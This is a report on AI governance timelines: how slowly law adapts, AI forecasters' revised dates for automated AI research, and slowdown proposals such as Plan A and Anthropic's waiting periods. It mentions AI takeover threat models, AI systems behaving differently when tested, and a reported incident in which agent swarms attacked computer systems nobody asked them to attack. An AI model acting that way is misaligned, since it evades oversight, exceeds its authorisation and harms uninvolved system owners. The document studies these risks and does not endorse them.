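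On 21 October, NIST approved its final plan for the switch, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, explains that under this plan NIST will officially discourage the two main families of older public-key encryption after 2030. Six weeks after approving the plan, NIST promised a faster schedule but gave no new dates.

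Suppose a quantum computer that can break today's encryption arrives at the start of 2033. An agency that finishes replacing that encryption at the end of 2031 is a year early, while one that finishes at the end of 2035 is three years late. If AI helps someone build the machine two years sooner, the first agency is late too.

### Emergencies that governments met quickly

Governments can do in weeks what normally takes years. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, the US Congress took 18 days to pass a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, even though the House of Representatives voted down the first version. Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel had already written a plan in April, in a memo known as "Break the Glass", which described how the government could buy up to $500 billion of mortgage assets from banks. The memo also listed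 alternatives, including buying shares in the banks, which the Treasury did in October.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took 45 days to pass the USA Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Officials had been asking for some of these powers since the 1990s, so much of the thinking and drafting was already done. Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 so that it would have to review them, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Marchant proposes expiry clauses as one remedy for slow law-making, but this case suggests that they don't reliably undo rushed laws.

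Covid-19 vaccines are a closer comparison for technical protections. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome was published. Researchers had already spent decades working on messenger RNA, the technology behind both vaccines, and had found a way to stabilise the spike protein of MERS, a related coronavirus. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturers could start production during the trials. Testing the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers still took months.

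In all three cases, fear produced political agreement very fast, and officials or scientists had something ready to use. Governments moved quickly in these cases, but there are more emergencies in which they dithered. Each disaster also left people able to respond, whereas even a law that took 18 days would be too late if the first unmistakable sign of danger from AI came after a point of no return.

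### Whether the law is really too slow

Marchant argued in 2011 that technology is accelerating and that the institutions overseeing it have become slower. The AI Act supports the first claim fairly well, since the Commission described the AI of 2021 and a different kind had become dominant before the negotiations ended.

The second claim, that lawmaking is slowing down, has less support in the EU. The Commission proposed the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, in January 2012, and it entered into force in May 2016, four years and four months later. The AI Act took a year less. Two laws can't establish a trend, and Marchant was writing largely about American institutions, but these two show no sign of a slowdown in Europe. AI may be advancing too fast for a legislature that works at its usual speed.

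Some lawyers doubt that new technology needs new law. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) that general rules about property and contracts would handle most disputes on the internet, just as they handle disputes about horses. Lyria Bennett Moses argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that technological change causes legal problems only in certain situations, such as when nobody can tell how an old rule applies or when the rule has lost its purpose. In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

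Existing laws already apply to AI, sometimes with almost no delay. Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is still fraud. But courts mostly apply these laws after someone has been harmed and can identify who did it. That is little use against a catastrophe, or against risks from a model that a company uses only internally, so someone has to impose duties in advance for those cases.

Others see delay as a political choice. Meg Leta Jones argued in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018) that law helps shape what a technology becomes and doesn't just follow it. Recent events give some support to the view that governments have time to act and choose not to. Chatham House, a London think tank, says France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models because they worried about competitiveness. It also says the US administration prefers to shield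 the industry from regulation.

The term "pacing problem" can cover delays that have different causes and need different remedies. Slow procedure is the easiest cause to fix. In her Verfassungsblog article, Emborg favoured letting the Commission change the list of high-risk uses without the full legislative process. Parliament and the member states could still object, but the Commission would not need their active approval. She admitted that this might reduce democratic legitimacy somewhat.

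Faster procedures don't help when people disagree about the aim. According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its own companies, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models. Chatham House thinks lasting international rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. The 2008 financial rescue followed that pattern. But waiting for a crisis uses up time to prepare, so work that can go ahead without agreement becomes more important.

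Much of that work is finding out what to require. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports the concerns of Elham Tabassi, a measurement science expert at the Brookings Institution. Engineers developed most evaluation methods for physical things that behave the same way every time, but some AI systems behave differently when they are being tested. Better tests may take years to develop. NIST needed more than seven years to choose encryption methods in a field where the mathematics was already decades old.

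Once rules are passed, regulators need money and staff to enforce them. Chatham House puts the EU's budget for implementing and enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion. It notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which it says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Regulators who can't hire enough engineers or rent enough computing power have to rely on what developers tell them. Some countries were slow even to set up their AI Act authorities, and changing the voting rules in Brussels would not have fixed that.

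The legal scholar Ji Weidong points out in UNU's *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* that legal systems took decades to settle down after the Industrial Revolution. That history is hard to dispute, but it only shows how long adjustment took when nobody had a deadline.

The total time also depends on which steps people can do at the same time. Suppose a law takes two years to pass, its technical standards take three years to write and a new inspectorate takes one year to staff. Done one after another, these steps take six years. If all three start together, they take three years, and passing the law faster would save no time because the standards would still take three years. Starting early risks wasting the work on the standards if legislators reject the law. Governments took a similar risk in 2020 when they paid for vaccines that might not have worked.

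## What forecasters expect, and how their dates have moved

The EU took five years and three months to get from proposing the AI Act to being able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. A government that proposed a law today and took as long would be able to enforce it in early 2032. Forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do by then, and several have changed their own dates more than once. The AI Futures Project has publicly explained its changes since April 2025, so its record shows unusually clearly why forecasts change.

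### From 2027 to the 2030s

In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, a fictional company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. By the end, AI research is moving 2,500 times faster than it would without AI's help, according to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*.

The forecasters behind AI 2027 expected events to take longer than their scenario describes. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI research starts to accelerate itself dramatically, slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other co-authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early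 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go more slowly.

Lifland's forecast was further from the headline date. His median for a superhuman coder, an AI that could take over a company's programming, was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, but he added time for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributes the delay to physical limits such as shortages of electricity and chips, but the AI Futures Project's main reason was that it now expected AI to speed up research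 less in the years before coding was fully automated. November's evidence would be directly relevant to that assumption.

### Shorter dates in April and August 2026

Within about three months, the forecast dates moved earlier again. In its April update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men had shortened their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

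After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80 percent time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes a little over six months to grow from one year to three, so this judgement alone brought his date forward by about half a year. No measurement can settle which figure is right, and the group later admitted that possibly no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

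In August the group therefore added two more methods. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, uses coding uplift, the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which a company would prefer AI to its human programmers, and *d* is the number of months that uplift minus 1 takes to double. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's best guesses as *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which puts the Automated Coder about 21 months away, in May 2028.

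The forecast date depends heavily on the guesses. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to November 2027. If today's uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date moves to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had picked the inputs for all three himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

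The group said in August that its forecasts hadn't changed much. The table gives the medians of the two authors who have taken part throughout.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
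| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row understates Kokotajlo's November change, because a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder. In August he had given the researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029, so his date for the same milestone moved by a year or more. Lifland's moved by about three years, from around 2030.

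Medians also don't show how unsure the authors were. In August Lifland thought there was a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. A third author, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029. He thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent.

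### How the November forecast works

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project posted its new forecast five days later. The project wanted to release the forecast quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If the causes multiply, AI's contribution is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, which leaves a factor of about 1.15 for everything else. By this measure, reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

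That is an abrupt reversal. Earlier in 2026 the group estimated that overall progress was at 65 percent of the pace its scenario had predicted, which it later revised to about 75 percent. But AI's boost to research, as Second Thoughts pointed out, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. Either AI's contribution grew very suddenly, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

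The authors then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in extra speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
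| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Filter the AI Futures Model to fit METR's finding | February 2027 |

The first three extrapolations assume that AI won't speed up research more than current trends imply, so their dates could be too late. The second also relies on self-reports, which may be too high, making its date too early. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can set off runaway progress without more chips, and critics dispute that condition. Several of the methods also draw on data from Anthropic alone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be.

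The AI Futures Model has many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. Each run uses one value for each input and simulates what follows. The filtered forecast includes only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. In a typical run in this group, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

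The dates moved later when the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. In many of the surviving runs, AI's contribution grew faster than a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November would require.

The authors made their own forecasts rather than simply adopting the filtered result. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do all white-collar work, a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author.

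### What the model's miss says about it

Less than three months before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A result that unlikely is a reason to check whether the model or the measurement is wrong, though a good model will sometimes assign a low probability to something that happens.

Suppose that in August someone saw a 90 percent chance that the model was sound and a 10 percent chance that it had left out something important, in which case METR's result had a 40 percent chance of occurring. After the report, the chance that the model is sound falls to about 47 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one surprising observation can undermine a trusted model.

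Filtering can't correct a flaw in the model's design, because it only selects the runs whose inputs fit the evidence, and those runs all use the same equations. If the equations misrepresent how AI speeds up research, the February 2027 date rests on the same mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations, including different inputs and changes to the model, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

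The miss also casts doubt on the December 2025 revision. The group had moved its dates back largely because it expected smaller speed-ups before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, that expectation was mistaken, though other forecasters shared it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

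The measurement could be wrong instead. METR said that a total speed-up of 1.3 wouldn't surprise it. If AI accounted for 80 percent of that, its share would be a factor of about 1.23, which is inside Greenblatt's range and would make the August model look much better.

### Objections from people who expect more time

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli published an explainer that largely backed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), posted on 22 November, he argues that people are reading too much into those findings.

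His main objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while superintelligence requires AI to master everything else as well. People who expect a long wait often accept that automated AI researchers may come soon, but doubt that one could quickly learn to run a business or win a court case, because it would need data from outside the laboratory. METR's report has no evidence on this. The argument is a good reason to treat the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as much less certain than the one for a superhuman AI researcher, but it doesn't make the researcher any less likely.

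Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He calculates that if this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, it would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, that would still leave a factor of about 1.6 from other causes, so the extra computing power would not explain the acceleration by itself.

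He therefore challenges the staff surveys too. He estimates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates from this that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent.

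His conversion probably understates AI's contribution, because the survey measured the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than over working without AI. The survey also covered a different company. Tadepalli thinks the true effect was only a little larger than the survey implies. Asking people what they would give up still seems better than asking them in a Slack poll to estimate how many times more productive AI makes them.

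The data Naam collected on real work at OpenAI and Google are also evidence against the early dates. Influential extrapolations imply that next year AI should be able to complete tasks that take people years, and Naam says the gap between forecasts and real work is growing every month.

### What other forecasters expect

Paul Christiano drew a more alarming conclusion than Tadepalli from the past few months. He co-invented a standard way of training chatbots with human feedback and later led safety at the US government's main AI agency. In three lectures in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals making the decisions, with people no longer able to stop them. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

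Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He gives no unconditional estimate, but he hopes the real chance is much lower because developers won't take the fastest path. He also says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any particular figure. His one-in-three forecast for the coming year is about whether such a powerful system will exist, not whether it will take over (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

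These warnings come from a small community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of AI overthrowing a government by May an outlier, and says most people in the field expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. It also notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has raised a similar alarm. Forecasters who know each other and read the same report tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction, so several of them shortening their dates in one month is weaker evidence than if they had done so independently.

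Mowshowitz wrote on 18 November that he agreed with the direction of the changes but thought some people were overreacting. He asked why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had previously given 2032 as his median for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person. Nearly three weeks after the METR report, he defended his expectation of superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). A few days later, he hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who has long expected a slower transition. Patel had thought it would be a debate, but found that the two agreed on far more than he expected (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

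Earlier in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gave his dates for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

| Forecaster | Stated | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50 percent in 2027, but not far under |
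| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | 24 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
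| Ord | Earlier in 2026 | AI able to take over, with science at double speed | Median 2038, 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years |

Erdil's median is 2040 and Kokotajlo's forecast is for 2027, but Erdil still gives a one-in-five chance to the event that Kokotajlo considers more likely than not. Patel reports that both saw this as a fairly small difference and agreed that either probability was high enough to require a sensible plan.

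Helen Toner remarked, in an essay that Ord quotes, that "long" timelines for advanced AI have become "crazy short". Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might come in 10 to 20 years, so work should start right away. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would come within 30 years. Many people who now consider themselves sceptics expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about 50 years away to about 5.

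Recent results give some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months typically took six to eighteen.

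That record covers progress towards milestones much nearer than superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If his forecast proves too early by the same proportion as the shorter-term ones, such AI could easily arrive in the 2030s instead.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

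Ord thinks the argument between short and long timelines is mostly a mistake. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, nobody is in a good position to tell whose judgment is best, and most of them are unsure themselves. He therefore recommends "broad timelines", which means taking the full range of credible dates seriously instead of choosing one.

Ord uses the example of a forecast Kokotajlo made, before the November update, of when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands this and says that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, which is a much better summary than "four years".

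Ord argues that uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive doesn't justify a government planning only for the date it prefers. He compares such a government to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because most experts also consider that outcome credible. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they may not agree until the event is happening. Ord wants governments to do more than they do now to protect against advanced AI arriving early.

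He also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting the later dates. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be leading, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have made voters much more supportive of regulation. A plan that depends on today's president or leading laboratory would then be of little use.

Long projects can also be worth starting even if they might finish too late. A book needs about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI roughly a 20 percent chance of arriving within that time, which reduces the book's expected value by only about 20 percent. A reader who accepts the November forecast should discount the book's value more heavily. But a project with only a 20 percent chance of finishing in time would still be worth twice as much on average as the short-term alternative if completing it would do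 ten times as much good.

Mowshowitz expects earlier dates but gives similar advice, because he judges a plan by whether it would work both if advanced AI arrived early and if it arrived late. In *AI #194*, he tells readers to be ready for a wild 2027 and also for a 2029 in which most things look normal.

Suppose a safety organisation has enough money for three years. If it spent everything on an emergency campaign in 2027, it would have closed by the time a crisis came in 2029. Spending the three years training inspectors would leave it unprepared for an early arrival, because they could start work only at the end. It could prepare for both an early and a late arrival by starting simple audits straight away and using part of the money to train people for better ones.

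Ord applies his advice to everyone's combined work, so people have more room to plan a single project around one date. A book that takes five years to write is useless if advanced AI arrives in 2027, but it can still belong in a mix of work that covers both early and late arrival.

### Where forecasts stop helping

We can't tell from these dates alone whether preparation will finish in time, because the forecasts don't cover how long preparation takes. A law that takes three years to prepare, begun in August 2026, would be ready in August 2029, five months before Lifland's August median for an Automated Coder and 21 months after Kokotajlo's.

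Nobody has a comparable figure for safety research. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher that reliably does what its developers intend. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. Both are judgements about how much time is needed, but neither comes from a timelines model. A forecaster could predict the arrival date correctly without knowing how long a safety method will take to develop.

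Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. If companies followed the November post's call for a slowdown, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher even though the forecast had been sound. A forecast could also speed up development if a company or government expected a rival to build such a system in 2027 and hurried in response.

The AI Futures Project tries to deal with this by forecasting what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It explicitly adopted that rule only in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the group's earlier published material suggested an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, while some authors were assuming none. Some of the changes in its earlier dates could therefore reflect differences in what the authors thought they were forecasting. The new rule makes the forecasts clearer but harder to check, because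 if a slowdown occurred, nobody could observe what would have happened without it.

Ord and Mowshowitz worry that people will dismiss every warning about AI if 2027 passes quietly. Many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although its authors had said it wasn't one. Mowshowitz accepts that forecasters should lose some credibility if events come late, but only in proportion to the confidence they expressed. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters will see events arrive after their median date half the time.

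Kokotajlo and Erdil have at least forecast the same event over the same period. Kokotajlo has said only that his probability is over 50 percent. Assuming it is 60 percent, if no such AI exists at the start of 2029 and nobody has slowed development, he will have given that outcome 40 percent and Erdil 80 percent. The result would favour Erdil's view by two to one, which is a good reason to move towards his view but not to ignore Kokotajlo's.

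## Starting from what a good outcome requires

Backward planners start with the outcome they want and add up the time each preparation needs. If the total is longer than the time left before advanced AI arrives, they can try to delay its arrival, whereas forecasters treat the arrival date as something to estimate.

Suppose researchers need 24 months to build a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its developers, and models dangerous enough to require it are 36 months away.

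| Situation | Months available | Months required | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| AI progress doubles in speed | 18 | 24 | −6 |
| AI also makes half the safeguard work three times faster | 18 | 16 | 2 |

In the last row, half the work takes 4 months instead of 12. The other half still takes 12, perhaps because researchers have to watch how models behave over months of ordinary use.

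Planners can also start from the deadline and calculate how much AI must speed up the research. To finish in 18 months, the researchers can spend at most 6 on the half that AI helps with, so AI must make that half at least twice as fast. If AI progress becomes four times as fast instead of twice, only 9 months remain. The half that AI doesn't help with takes 12 months, so the researchers can't finish in time however much AI speeds up the other half. They must settle for a weaker safeguard unless somebody slows AI development. If AI still triples their speed on half the work, they need 16 months, seven more than they have.

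People who have tried this exercise for advanced AI disagree about how much extra time they need. Some would welcome a year or two, and others want at least a decade.

### Plan A and the extra decade

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander asks what it would take to tell our children honestly that we rose to the occasion. The post introduces *AI 2040: Plan A*, the July 2026 successor to *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project calls the new scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

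The authors want superintelligence to arrive only once researchers know how to align it, which means making it reliably pursue what people intend. They also want many companies and countries to share power over it. In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. From 2030 to 2035, developers may build AI as good as top human experts but no better. A formal pause then lasts until 2040 while researchers improve alignment.

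In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo says companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let each country take the time it needs without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

Plan A would hardly feel slow. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. Much of AI's benefit and much of the upheaval would therefore arrive during the slowdown.

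Nobody has measured how close alignment research is to succeeding, so the length of the delay is a judgement. Lifland (2026) explains the group's reasoning in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Making the risk very small would therefore take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks China probably has to take part.

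This timetable may be too slow if the group's own November forecast is right, because a deal in 2029 would come about two years after the superhuman AI researcher the group now expects in 2027. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

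The negotiators could aim for Plan A or for something stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. It would limit how much computation developers may use in training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Because the halt would end only when the safety work is done, it could last a very long time.

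Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He has a point, because governments can't adopt a deal that nobody has worked out. But a plan for a slowdown adds no time to prepare until somebody carries it out.

### Amodei's question about extra time

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wants a much shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that earlier calls for a pause had made little sense to him because it wasn't clear to him what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or significantly deceive people. Slowing down to study their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

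By September 2026 he thought the models had become extremely valuable for this research. He believed that if researchers used even an extra year or two to advance alignment before the models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

He was also more worried, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

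In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder proposes that companies use the time to run their operations more reliably, work on alignment, test models for longer and improve interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside models. An extra year would help some of this work more predictably than the rest, because a company can schedule fixes to its security procedures but not discoveries about how a model thinks.

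Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, including desks, badges and laptops, so the evaluators can check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. They would start with narrow subjects, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement.

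The evaluators matter to the other two steps because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing so.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned part of this into a proposal for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles. Three would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth would impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Under the fifth, the government would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

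In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic also took steps of its own, delaying pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks and adopting an experimental 14-day waiting period. Lifland used his group's model to estimate how much time such measures would gain.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
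| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

The six-week delay gains so little because research continues during it. A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects add up, but a company can still use its older models for research while it waits. These estimates come from the same group whose model had just failed to predict METR's finding, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Even so, five months is less than half of the shorter delay that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically allows for six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

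The fifth principle could gain much more time, depending on where lawmakers set the thresholds and what they accept as proof of safety. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe.

An American slowdown of a year or two would use up the country's lead over China. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore wants to widen the lead through tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft, and argues that doing so over three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate. But his warning about swarms of agents covers the next six to twelve months, so this approach may work too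 late.

### Preparations that only work beforehand

People may need time for more than alignment. The research group Forethought argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within ten years. It estimates that the cognitive labour available from AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. It says that even at half the present rate of improvement, AI could contribute more to technological progress than all human researchers and then grow by another factor of a million within a decade.

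If a century of technological change happened in a decade, technology would be changing ten times as fast as usual. Lawmakers who took as long as the EU did over the AI Act would then start enforcing their rules after more than 50 years' worth of technical change. But Forethought's growth figures are for thinking, and much new technology also needs laboratories, factories and trials, which may not speed up as much.

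The argument for preparing early holds even if the speed-up is less than tenfold. Forethought argues that people can't leave all the remaining problems to aligned superintelligence, even though it should be better than they are at designing institutions. Some problems will arrive before it does, and some solutions are feasible only if people start on them beforehand. Agreements to share power are Forethought's best example. While several countries and companies might still win the race, each has a reason to accept a deal that protects the losers, but whichever one wins will have much less reason to accept it afterward.

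The deadline for a treaty on sharing power is when the likely winner becomes obvious, which may be years before superintelligence exists. Planners might safely wait to write other rules, such as those on who owns resources in space, and use better AI to help. Sorting preparations this way reduces how much people have to finish early, but it carries a risk, because anything they postpone depends on the AI being trustworthy when they ask for its help.

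### Limits without a date

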